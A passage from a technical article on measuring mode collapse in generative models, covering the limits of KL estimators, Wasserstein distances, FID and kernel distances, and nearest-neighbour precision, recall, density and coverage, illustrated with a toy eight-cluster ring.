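forward KL ≈ d × (average of ln(ν/ρ)) + ln(M/(N − 1)).

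If the model covers the data, the two distances are similar and the estimate is near zero. Where the model misses part of the data, ν is much larger than ρ.

On the ring, with k = 1 and 1,000 samples on each side, real points in model A's two empty clusters have a typical ρ of about 0.016 and a ν of about 1.25. Each of these points contributes nearly 9 nats, and the whole estimate is about 2 nats, while the true value is 26 or more. With 100,000 samples on each side, ρ shrinks by a factor of ten and the estimate rises to about 3. The estimator flags the dropped clusters, but its value depends as much on the sample size as on the model, so it needs a null comparison at the same sample size.

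The bias gets worse with dimension. On a set of binary images whose true KL was known, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found nearest-neighbour estimates reliable from 6 to 15 dimensions and increasingly too low beyond that. The choice of k also matters. In four dimensions, *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) got the most reliable results with k equal to the square root of the sample size. It also notes that the number of samples needed to estimate a density generally grows exponentially with dimension. Resampling does not correct the estimate. In a ten-dimensional simulation with 1,000 test points, the confidence intervals that Gao and colleagues built from nearest-neighbour KL estimates did not reliably contain the true difference.

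### How large a KL samples can certify

A different estimator cannot remove the limit altogether. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a lower bound on the KL that holds with high confidence for any distributions cannot exceed ln N when it is computed from N samples from Q, even if P is known exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for the usual case, in which both distributions are known only from samples.

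Applied to collapse, the proof starts with a model Q that never produces some part of the target P. A second model draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Its density is at least p(x)/N everywhere, so its forward KL is at most ln N. With probability at least one quarter, all N of its draws come from Q, and its output then looks exactly like Q's. A method that certified a forward KL above ln N for Q would therefore too often certify it for the second model as well, where it is false.

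With 50,000 samples the ceiling is 10.8 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take about 10⁴³ samples. A reported KL of several hundred nats between two sets of images therefore rests on assumptions about the distributions. The ceiling doesn't apply to the likelihood comparison of Gao and colleagues, because they use the models' own densities.

### Wasserstein distance and dimension

Wasserstein distance stays finite when the samples share no points, which made it attractive for training and evaluating GANs. Its weakness is the error from finite samples, which *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains. Balls of radius r around n sample points in d dimensions cover a volume proportional to n × rᵈ. When r is well below n^(−1/d), they miss most of the distribution, and the missed part has to move at least r to reach a sample point. Even a perfect model therefore scores around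 n^(−1/d) or more. Weed and Bach (2017) showed in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that this rate is exact for W₁.

Halving the error in a W₁ estimate in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten and about a million times in twenty. Twenty is roughly the number of dimensions in which common image collections actually vary. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured W₁ between pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, where the true distance is zero. With 10,000 samples the measured distance was still far from zero, and they extrapolated that reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

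The same group found that this error can make the Wasserstein distance between raw samples favour a collapsed model over a perfect one. They compared fresh samples from a Gaussian with a second sample from the same Gaussian and with a batch that only repeated the mean. Above about 15 dimensions, the repeated mean got the better score. In d dimensions, a Gaussian point typically lies √d from the mean and √(2d) from another random point. Matching pairs each point with a closer partner than a random one, but in high dimensions that partner is still typically farther away than the mean. The result also held for real pictures, where copies of one blurry average face were closer to the CelebA portraits than a batch of genuine portraits was.

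Sampling error can distort Wasserstein distances even in two dimensions. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* points out that if the data form separate clusters, chance differences in the number of points in each cluster force mass to move between clusters. By a rough calculation, this puts two fair samples of 1,000 points from the ring about 0.1 apart, which is more than model B's true distance of 0.06.

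There are partial remedies. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) shows when an evaluator can subtract much of the upward bias. Sliced Wasserstein distances project both samples onto many random lines and average the one-dimensional distances. Their error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on dimension, but random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look like bell curves, so a sliced distance can miss the same collapses as a scatter plot of a random plane. *Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) puts extra weight on mass that must travel far, which emphasises rare and missing modes, and reports a profile over several weightings. In one comparison, DCGAN, an older GAN, beat its rival mainly where most of the data lie, and lost much of its lead when long-distance transport was penalised more heavily.

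### Splitting the score in three

Reverse KL combines the plausibility and variety of samples in one score, though an evaluator would like to measure them separately. As a result, models with opposite faults can have nearly equal scores. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) give an example with ten-dimensional Gaussians in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*. A model with a quarter of the target's variance has a reverse KL of 3.18, and one with two and a half times the target's variance has 2.92.

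Their remedy is to report three numbers, each measured against the entropy of the real data so that a perfect model gets zero on all of them:

- *Precision cross-entropy* is the average of −ln p(x) over generated samples, minus H(P). It rises when the samples are implausible.
- *Recall cross-entropy* is the average of −ln q(x) over real data, minus H(P). It is equal to forward KL.
- *Recall entropy* is H(Q) − H(P). It falls when the generated samples are less spread out than real ones.

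Reverse KL is the first minus the third. For the ten-dimensional Gaussians, the narrow model scores −3.75 on precision cross-entropy and −6.93 on recall entropy, while the wide one scores +7.50 and +4.58, so the signs now separate them. On the ring:

| | Precision cross-entropy | Recall cross-entropy | Recall entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | infinite | −0.288 |
| Model B | −0.75 | 1.614 | −1.386 |
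| Model C | 0 | 0.596 | −0.751 |

Fox and colleagues interpret low recall entropy combined with low precision cross-entropy as shrinkage. Only model B, whose samples sit closer to the cluster centres than real data do, meets both conditions. Recall entropy alone would not identify it, because all three collapses lower that score. Precision cross-entropy is exactly zero for A and C only because the ring's clusters are equally dense. If one real mode were denser than the rest, a model that overproduced it would also have a precision cross-entropy below zero and could be mistaken for a shrunken one. Computing the scores separately for each class removes that ambiguity.

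In practice, all three are estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. Fox and colleagues tested them on ImageNet images in DINOv2 features. To cause shrinkage, they raised the classifier-free guidance of DiT-XL/2 through five levels. Recall entropy changed substantially, while recall cross-entropy and two other coverage scores hardly changed. To cause dropping, they took 100 generated images from each of 1,000 classes and removed 100 classes at a time until 100 classes remained. Recall cross-entropy changed, while recall entropy stayed roughly constant. The Fréchet distance did not distinguish the two faults.

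The separation is cleaner than the ring would suggest, and the number of dimensions probably explains part of the difference. Removing nine tenths of equally common classes lowers the entropy by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The DINOv2 model in these tests describes an image with 1,024 numbers, and the estimator multiplies the average log-distance by that dimension, so shrinking every distance by 1% lowers the estimated entropy by about 10 nats. A drop in recall entropy is therefore good evidence of shrinkage in such a space, but a steady value is no evidence that all the classes are still there. Both tests used large planted collapses, and neither included misweighting, where every class is present but in the wrong proportion.

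When the target density has a known formula, two of the three numbers can be computed without nearest neighbours. *SCORENF* (2025), a study of samplers for such targets, reports both the negative log-likelihood of real samples under the model and that of model samples under the target. A high first value with a low second value indicates mode collapse. The opposite pattern indicates that the model covers all the modes but also places probability between them.

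Each of Fox and colleagues' scores is an average over individual samples, so an evaluator can also sort the real images by how much they contribute to recall cross-entropy. The images that contribute most are the ones with no generated image nearby.

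## Fréchet and kernel distances between features

Held-out likelihood requires a model whose density can be computed, and nearest-neighbour and Wasserstein estimates need too many samples in high dimensions. Fréchet and kernel distances avoid both problems by comparing averages computed from the features. The choice of averages determines which kinds of collapse the distance can miss.

### How to compute FID

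The Fréchet inception distance, which dates from 2017, takes four steps:

1. Pass every real and generated image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers in the layer before its output.
2. Average each feature over the real images to get the mean μ(P), and over the generated images to get μ(Q).
3. Compute the covariance matrices Σ(P) and Σ(Q). Each has the variances of the features on its diagonal and the covariances of pairs of features elsewhere.
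4. Combine them, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal:

FID = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖² + Tr(Σ(P) + Σ(Q) − 2(Σ(P)^½ Σ(Q) Σ(P)^½)^½).

The Fréchet distance between two sets of features is the squared Wasserstein distance (the version that averages squared movements) between two Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the sets. With a single feature, it equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With several uncorrelated features, it is the sum of these amounts over the features.

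### KID, CMMD and other kernel distances

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two samples are. The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

(average k over real pairs) + (average k over generated pairs) − 2 × (average k over mixed pairs).

Three scores of this form differ in their kernel and features. The kernel inception distance (KID) uses Inception features and the cubic kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of features. CMMD uses CLIP features and a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). KAD, designed for audio, also uses a Gaussian kernel and sets σ to the median distance between samples.

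Radzikowski and Modrzejewski expand the cubic kernel and obtain an exact formula:

KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

Δ is the difference between P and Q, M₂ contains the average product of every pair of features, and M₃ contains the average product of every three. KID therefore depends on third moments, which FID does not use.

The two formulas give these values when applied directly to the coordinates of the ring. The last row shows a new model that keeps every second cluster and puts a quarter of its samples in each.

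| | Fréchet distance | Cubic kernel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (drops two clusters) | 0.11 to 0.52 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Model B (halves the width) | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |
| Model C (overweights one cluster) | 1.72 | 7.2 |
| Every other cluster | 0 | 0 |

Model A's scores depend on which two clusters are missing. Losing two neighbouring clusters shifts the mean and worsens the scores most, while losing two opposite clusters leaves the mean unchanged. Model B looks perfect because almost all of the variance comes from the spacing between clusters. Each coordinate has a variance of 2.01, and the width of the clusters contributes only 0.01 of it, so halving that width lowers the total to 2.0025.

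### Different distributions, zero distance

The model in the last row has lost four of the target's eight modes. Its remaining centres are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), so its mean is zero and each centre coordinate has an average square of (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. The eight original centres have the same mean and average squares. Both covariance matrices therefore have 2.01 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, and the Fréchet distance is exactly zero.

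The cubic kernel distance is also zero, because symmetry makes all third moments zero in both distributions. The distributions first differ in their fourth moments, where the average fourth power of a centre coordinate is 6 for the target and 8 for the model.

The cube example, in which a model kept four of eight corners, is a slightly easier case. The Fréchet distance is also zero, but the average product of the three coordinates is 0 for the target and 1 for the model, so the cubic kernel distance is 2/9, or about 0.22. With four or more coordinates, the same construction leaves all first, second and third moments unchanged, so both distances are zero.

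Chen proves in *What FID Hides* that every distribution with finite, nonzero variance shares its mean and covariance with some different distribution, so the Fréchet distance between the two is zero. The second distribution can be a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance or, if the first is already Gaussian, a set of random plus and minus signs, shifted and rescaled to match. Vashist and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian and a uniform distribution over a cube whose sides run from −√3 to √3. Changing the encoder does not remove this weakness, since a Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features also uses only means and covariances.

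A Gaussian kernel distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee holds for unlimited data, so the distance may miss differences when it is estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

### Noise that outscores photographs

Chen exploited this blind spot with the optimised noise images described earlier, which had an FID of 24.7, against 58.6 for held-out real images. KID did not separate the noise from the real images either, since it was practically zero for both (−0.00005 for the noise and 0.00001 for the real images). The same procedure on CIFAR-10 produced an FID of 31.1, against 76.0 for real images.

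The noise could score better than real images because it matched the reference sample's chance errors. A fresh set of real images has different chance errors, and this mismatch increases FID. Chen found the same effect without any images, by drawing features from a Gaussian fitted to the reference sample. On CIFAR-10, these artificial features scored 1.16 in Inception's feature space, while features from real images scored 2.52. In the feature space of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the scores were 33.9 and 76.5.

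Larger samples reduce FID's bias, but FID still cannot detect collapse that preserves the mean and covariance of the features. Chen built a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real features and drew fresh samples from it. Its FID was 24.5 with 2,000 samples per side and 2.00 with 25,000, almost equal to the null values of 24.3 and 1.99.

ZID, Chen's own score, clearly separated the noise from the photographs, with 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for held-out real images. Chen notes that the optimisation used the same reference sample as the test, so the noise's p-value of 0.002 describes this pair of image sets and is not a calibrated false-alarm rate.

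### Sampling error and its effect on rankings

FID is biased upward because the estimated covariance matrices contain sampling error. KID's usual estimator leaves out the comparison of each sample with itself, so it averages zero for a perfect model and can be slightly negative.

The size of FID's bias is easy to work out in one case. Suppose the reference distribution is known exactly and has d independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and the model has the same features with standard deviation s. With n generated samples, the covariance part of the bias is approximately

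s × d(d + 1)/(4n).

For d = 2,048, n = 50,000 and a perfect model (s = 1), the bias is about 21. Real image features vary mostly in far fewer than 2,048 directions, so their bias is smaller. Because of the factor s, a narrower model has a smaller bias than a wider one with the same number of samples.

This explains a puzzling result in Chen's study, where shrinking real features by 10% changed the FID from 19.50 to 19.43. Let F be the FID between two real samples, S their total variance, and c the factor by which one sample shrinks toward its mean. If the difference in means is negligible, the formula for FID becomes

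FID(c) = (1 − c)² S + cF.

The first term is the true penalty for shrinkage, and the second is the sampling error, which falls as the spread of the samples shrinks. Chen's two values imply that S is about 188. The formula then gives 23.1 for c = 0.8 and 23.3 for c = 1.1, which fits Chen's observation that FID was nearly equal at those two settings. The formula also implies that FID is lowest at a shrinkage of about 5%, and that a model's spread has to shrink by more than 10% before the model scores worse than real data. With 25,000 images per side, where F is 1.99, that threshold falls to about 1%.

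Chen also found the effect in a trained model. BigGAN, an image GAN, has a truncation setting that trades variety for quality. Tightening it from 1.0 to 0.8 improved the FID from 90.0 to 88.7, although the total variance of the features fell from 82% to 79% of the real images' variance. The comparison used 450 images per side.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026; the first author is a different Chen) analyzes the bias mathematically for Gaussian features and an exactly known reference. They prove that with d features and n samples, the bias can be as large as a constant times d²/n, while the random variation is much smaller. They also cite an earlier example with 2,048 features in which FIDs from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

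The usual correction, FID∞, relies on the bias being close to a/n, where a depends on the model but not on the sample size. One version splits N images into groups of N/3 and 2N/3 and computes

2 × FID(2N/3 images) − FID(N/3 images).

The a/n terms cancel for any value of a. For example, if the true value is 3 and a is 100,000, splitting 50,000 images into groups of about 16,667 and 33,333 gives FIDs of 9 and 6, and 2 × 6 − 9 = 3.

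Chen and colleagues extend this idea by using more groups to cancel the terms in 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. Their strongest estimator, Relative Taylor Debiasing, instead estimates the error terms from separate batches. For a fixed accuracy and d features, the number of samples required grows as d² for ordinary FID, d^1.5 for FID∞ and d for the new estimator, and they prove that no method can achieve slower growth than d. With 2,048 features, these values are about 4.2 million, 93,000 and 2,000, but they leave out constant factors, so they illustrate the growth rates and are not recommended sample sizes.

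The team tested seven ImageNet generators with three encoders, comparing estimates from 10,000 to 50,000 images with estimates from 300,000. In some settings, ordinary FID was still noticeably too high at 300,000. Their second-order extrapolation with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. Some of the reference values came from the corrected estimators, which may slightly favour those estimators. Even with the correction, FID compares only means and covariances, so a perfect estimate is still zero for the model that kept every other cluster.

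### Two planted collapses

The table shows how often a permutation test on each score detected the collapses that Chen planted in CIFAR-10 features, with 200 images per side. Coverage is the share of real images with a generated image in their neighbourhood. Density reflects how many real neighbourhoods contain each generated image.

| | 5% shrinkage | Two of ten classes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.08 | 0.93 |
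| KID | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Coverage | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Density | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| ZID | 0.97 | 0.85 |

ZID is best for shrinkage but behind FID, KID and Coverage for dropped classes. No score is best in both columns because the two changes affect different properties of the sample. Dropping two classes usually moves the mean, because the missing images have a different mean from the rest, and this raises FID and KID. It also leaves the real images of those classes without close generated neighbours, so Coverage falls. Density hardly changes, because the remaining generated images have as many real neighbours as before.

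Shrinkage does not change the mean. It raises the true FID by only 0.25% of the total variance, and the lower sampling error offsets part of that increase. Most real images still have a generated image nearby, so Coverage changes little. Density rises because the generated images have moved into the crowded middle of the data, where each falls inside more real neighbourhoods. A rise in Density normally suggests better fidelity, so Density detects shrinkage only if the evaluator treats an unusually high value as a warning.

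The pattern was similar on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. FID detected 5% shrinkage 8% of the time and the loss of half the classes 94% of the time. Density detected the shrinkage 92% of the time and the class loss 5% of the time.

Chen also tested whether the scores rank severe shrinkage as worse than mild shrinkage. Out of 100 pairs, ZID ranked all of them correctly, KID 64 and FID 27. FID did worse than chance, as expected from the formula for FID(c) at small sample sizes.

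### Too little spread or too much

FID and KID are unchanged if the real and generated samples swap places, so neither can show whether the model's samples vary too little or too much. Chen's signed dispersion score can. For samples of equal size, the calculation is as follows:

1. Pool the real and generated samples and assign a similarity to each pair.
2. Add up the similarities among real samples to get U(real), and among generated samples to get U(gen).
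3. Compute D = U(real) − U(gen).
4. Subtract the average value of D over shuffled labels, and divide by its standard deviation.

If the generated samples are more alike than the real ones, D is negative, which Chen calls under-dispersion. A positive value means over-dispersion. Kernel distances use the sum U(real) + U(gen) rather than the difference. In high dimensions, shrinkage pushes one term above its shuffled average and the other below it, so the changes largely cancel in the sum but add up in the difference.

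Chen computes D with three measures of similarity, one based on nearest-neighbour ranks and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. The method reports a direction only if a permutation test on the three values is significant and the individually large values have the same sign. ZID's six statistics are the three differences and three matching sums.

Guidance sweeps show why the sign is useful. Chen generated 500 images for each of six ImageNet classes with DiT-XL/2 at four guidance strengths. The results for one class were:

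| Guidance strength γ | FID | Signed score | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | +41.1 | too much spread |
| 2 | 20.2 | −50.3 | too little |
| 4 | 27.7 | −100.2 | too little |
| 8 | 38.4 | −148.3 | too little |

FID was similar at strengths 1 and 8, although the samples had too much spread at 1 and too little at 8. At each strength, the signed score had the same direction for all six classes. FID was lowest at strength 2 for every class, but the signed score already indicated too little spread there. SiT-XL/2, a related model, showed the same change from too much spread to too little, except that one of its six classes had no assigned direction at strength 2.

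The sign is not always clear. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had too little spread when it generated images in five steps, but the three measures gave conflicting results at 15 and 25 steps and for the optimised noise images. A negative score also does not show whether the collapse is shrinkage or misweighting, because producing too many samples from one cluster also makes samples more alike.

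### Kernels when the mean stays in place

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski designed several collapses that hardly move the mean, to test whether kernel distances detect anything besides a shift in the mean. They had found that KAD detects a uniform 10% shrinkage that KID usually misses. In a harder version, they moved every sample 10% closer to the centre of its own cluster, which keeps the overall mean and the cluster weights exactly the same. Model B has this kind of mode shrinkage. With 780 samples per side, KAD detected it in 19 or 20 of 20 runs in all five feature spaces, while KID did so in at most 2. With a 25% shrinkage, KID still detected it in only 7 to 25 of 50 runs. A permutation test using FID's formula detected this collapse in every run in the four spaces tried, so FID can detect some changes in spread.

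KID's formula includes the second and third moments, but with 780 samples, random variation in the score hides differences in those moments. Gaussian kernels can have a related problem when σ is large compared with the distances between samples, because the kernel distance is then close to ‖Δμ‖²/σ², which depends only on the means.

The results for missing modes were worse. Deleting half of the largest of ten clusters moved the mean, which let KID and KAD detect the loss. Shifting the sample back to its original mean left the missing half-cluster as the only fault, and KAD then detected it in at most 4 of 50 runs and KID in at most 3 of 50. Narrower Gaussian kernels did better in some feature spaces but not others, detecting the loss in anywhere from 2 of 20 runs to 34 of 50.

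Replacing the deleted samples with copies of the remaining ones made 8% to 10% of the sample duplicates. Narrow kernels then detected the change in every run, but they also did so when the sample contained duplicates and no cluster was missing, so these detections are not evidence that the kernels noticed the missing cluster. Tests that simulate collapse should therefore replace the deleted samples with fresh real data.

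Changing the kernel's width can also reverse a ranking. In one audio feature space, the music generator Stable Audio scored better than MusicGen in 19 of 20 comparisons with KAD's kernel, but MusicGen scored better in all 20 with a narrower Gaussian kernel. The data do not show which ranking is right. The study did not test CMMD, so its findings about Gaussian kernels do not transfer directly to CLIP features.

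### Proposed replacements

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sliced Wasserstein distance between features. The method projects the real and generated features onto 100 to 1,000 random directions. For each direction, it sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. It then averages over all directions and multiplies by 3d, where d is the feature dimension, to put the score on a scale similar to FID's. For Inception features, 3d is about 6,000.

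With 5,000 images per set, MIND reliably separated a diffusion model's images from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also over 100 times faster to compute, not counting image generation. It ranked five training checkpoints about as well as a Gaussian kernel distance did.

The experiment most relevant to collapse started with 4,096 copies of one image. The team altered the pixels, with no visible change, until the features had approximately the mean and covariance of real data. Although a person would still see one picture 4,096 times, FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and the Gaussian kernel distance fell to 12.2%. MIND fell the least, to 31.1%.

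Berthet and colleagues did not test shrinkage or missing classes. Chen did, and found that MIND detected the 5% shrinkage 18% of the time and the two missing classes 83% of the time, rates close to FID's. A likely reason is that most random projections have a bell-curve shape, which leaves little to compare beyond centre and width.

Vashist and colleagues split the Chamfer distance into two scores. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated sample to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real sample to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 had similar FIDs (2.09 and 1.92) but very different Chamfer-Coverage (62.6 and 53.9). Each real image has its own distance, so the evaluator can also list the images that the model covers worst.

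Vashist and colleagues planted three changes in sets of 50,000 real ImageNet images:

| | FID | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.76 | 11.21 | 10.09 |
| Half of the 1,000 classes dropped | 7.80 | 11.19 | 11.23 |
| 100 classes raised from 10% to 50% of images | 7.72 | 11.21 | 10.26 |
| Only 10,000 distinct images, each repeated five times | 3.47 | 11.26 | 10.53 |

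Chamfer-Coverage rises clearly when classes are missing but only slightly when they are misweighted, although the two faults have nearly the same FID. On the ring, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, it would be about 0.02 for a perfect model, 0.3 for model A and 0.03 for model C. Misweighting has little effect because a cluster that receives too few samples still has some near every real point.

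Chamfer-Coverage also depends on sample size. In a related test, it fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the number of real images used in place of the model's output rose from 10,000 to 50,000, a change almost as large as that from dropping half the classes. The paper does not test shrinkage, but Chamfer-Fidelity would probably improve for a model like B, whose samples lie where real data are densest.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, keep FID but split it by direction. The Fréchet distance is the average squared movement needed to turn the Gaussian fitted to the real features into the one fitted to the generated features. The directional Fréchet distance is the part of that movement along one direction, and the parts add up to the total over any full set of perpendicular directions. For model C on the ring, 84% of the distance comes from movement along the line through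 the overweighted cluster and the centre.

A comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, gave an FID of 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. Comparing this direction with descriptions encoded by CLIP showed that it mostly reflected simple composition, with single subjects appearing more often in the generated images than in the photographs. As the number of denoising steps rose from 15 to 50, an automated quality score improved while FID got worse, and two thirds of that worsening came from the same direction. Another direction, related to lighting and to indoor or outdoor settings, had the right mean but only 56% of the real variance, a sign of shrinkage.

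A scalar score can conceal a severe loss. For example, 58% of the 467 protein structures that the model La-Proteina generated contained no beta sheets, which along with helices are the main building blocks of protein structure. Yet the direction that separates sheets from helices accounted for only 5.5% of the Fréchet distance, while a direction related to structural regularity accounted for 66%. Along two other directions, the generated structures had only 5% and 16% of the variance of the real ones.

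The decomposition uses the same means and covariances as FID, so it is zero in every direction when FID is zero. Naming the directions also takes judgement. The concepts tried for COCO matched the main direction fairly well (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) but the second direction less well (0.49).

### Why FID remains in use

Lee and Kim argue that a scalar score is useful because it makes models easy to compare, which encourages competition. FID also has almost a decade of published results, so a new model needs an FID score to be compared with older ones. Berthet and colleagues chose MIND's scale factor to make the new score resemble FID and so help its adoption.

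FID also detects some serious failures well, such as missing classes, but it is much less useful for separating the best current models. Vashist and colleagues report an FID of 0.39 for two generators trained to reduce it, below the 0.85 of 50,000 real training images. When two models' scores are that close, an evaluator can still report FID for comparison with earlier work, but should choose between the models using other measures, including at least one that is sensitive to shrinkage.

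## Measuring coverage with nearest neighbours

A Fréchet or kernel distance combines fidelity (how plausible the samples are) and coverage (how much of the target they reach) into one number. Sajjadi and colleagues separated them in 2018, because FID hardly distinguished the two digit GANs described earlier, which had opposite faults. *Precision* is the share of Q that P could have produced, and *recall* is the share of P that Q could produce. A model that drops modes should have high precision and low recall. On the ring, model A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75.

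These definitions use only the *support* of each distribution, the region where it puts any probability. Model C reaches every cluster, so its ideal precision and recall are both 1, however badly it weights the clusters.

The 2018 method estimated the supports with k-means clusters. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) report in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that the method's results depended on where the clusters started, and that it produced a curve of values instead of two numbers. In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with nearest neighbours. Most papers that report precision and recall for image generators now use this "improved" version.

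### Four scores built from balls

The method starts with N real samples and M generated ones, usually as feature vectors, and a small whole number k. Each real sample is the centre of a real ball, whose radius is the distance to that sample's k-th nearest real neighbour. Generated balls are defined the same way among the generated samples. A ball is small where samples are dense and large where they are sparse.

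- Precision = (generated samples inside at least one real ball) / M
- Recall = (real samples inside at least one generated ball) / N
- Density = (1/(kM)) × Σ (number of real balls that contain a generated sample), summed over the generated samples
- Coverage = (real balls that contain at least one generated sample) / N

Naeem and colleagues introduced density and coverage, which use only balls around real samples. They avoided balls around generated samples because models produce outliers, and the ball around an outlier can be large enough to contain real data that the model never imitates. They tested this on StyleGAN images of faces and bedrooms. Adding the strangest images to the set raised recall by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

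### Six points by hand

Suppose the real samples are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and k = 3.

| Real sample | Distance to its third nearest neighbour | Its ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 to 5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 to 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 to 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 to 11 |

Three models each generate six samples.

| Generated samples | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
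|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The number 4 lies inside all six real balls, so a single sample there brings coverage to 1. The model that produces only 4 therefore has the same coverage as the good model, and a higher density. Its collapse shows up in recall, which is 0 because its generated balls have radius zero and contain no real samples.

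Recall is misleading for the last model. The generated sample at 4 is far from the other generated samples, and its third-nearest neighbour is at 22. Its ball therefore has a radius of 18 and contains all the real data, so recall is 1.

With k = 3 and only six real samples, each ball spans a large part of the data. Evaluators usually set k to about 5 and use thousands of samples, but one generated sample can still cover many real ones. Park and Kim point out in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* that when generated samples are less spread out than real ones, each can fall inside several real balls and raise coverage. Density can also grow very large, reaching nearly 1,000 in their test with 64-dimensional Gaussians as they changed the spread of the generated samples.

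### What a perfect model scores

Coverage has one advantage over recall, which is that its value for a perfect model is easy to derive. A real ball contains no generated samples exactly when the k samples nearest to its centre, real and generated together, are all real. If P and Q are the same and the two sets are equally large, each of those samples is real with a probability of about one half. Expected coverage is therefore about

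1 − 1/2ᵏ,

or 0.969 for k = 5. Naeem and colleagues prove the exact formula, which doesn't depend on the kind of data or its dimension, and prove that expected density is 1. Precision and recall have no such formula. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, they were 0.68 and 0.67, so a recall of 0.67 can belong to a perfect model, and only a null comparison shows whether it does.

The argument extends to misweighting. If the model gives a neighbourhood s times the probability it should have, each of the nearest samples is real with probability 1/(1 + s), and coverage there is about 1 − 1/(1 + s)ᵏ. Averaging this over the ring for large samples and k = 5 gives:

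| | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0.97 |
| Model A (drops two clusters) | 0.74 |
| Model B (halves the width) | 0.66 |
| Model C (overweights one cluster) | 0.84 |

Coverage is clearly too low for all three models, but you can't identify the fault from the value alone. Model C has the best coverage of the three despite having the largest missing mass, 0.525. Each of its seven neglected clusters receives only 40% of its proper weight but is still 81% covered.

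Recall barely responds to misweighting, because the balls around generated samples grow as those samples become rarer, so a few samples can still span a neglected cluster. Naeem and colleagues confirmed this with ten clusters in 64 dimensions. When they removed clusters one at a time, both recall and coverage fell. When they reduced the share of samples in nine clusters together, coverage fell gradually, but recall hardly moved until the remaining cluster held 90% of the samples. They found the same pattern with handwritten digits.

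### Two spheres that never touch

In high dimensions, all four scores can be badly wrong. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) shows this with real data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and generated data on the surface of a sphere of radius r with the same centre. The surfaces share no points unless r = 1, so precision and recall should both be near zero except when r is very close to 1. This holds in two dimensions, but in high dimensions a smaller generated sphere gets high precision and low recall, and a larger one gets low precision and high recall.

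This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two real samples are therefore about √(1 + 1) = 1.41 apart. Unless the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension, nearest neighbours are only slightly closer than that, so every real ball has a radius of about 1.41. Two generated samples are about 1.41r apart, so the generated balls have a radius of about 1.41r. A real sample and a generated one are about √(1 + r²) apart.

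A generated sample falls inside a real ball if √(1 + r²) is less than 1.41, which means r < 1. A real sample falls inside a generated ball if √(1 + r²) is less than 1.41 × r, which means r > 1.

| Radius r of the generated sphere | Real to generated distance | Radius of real balls | Radius of generated balls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1 | 0 |
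| 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 0 | 1 |

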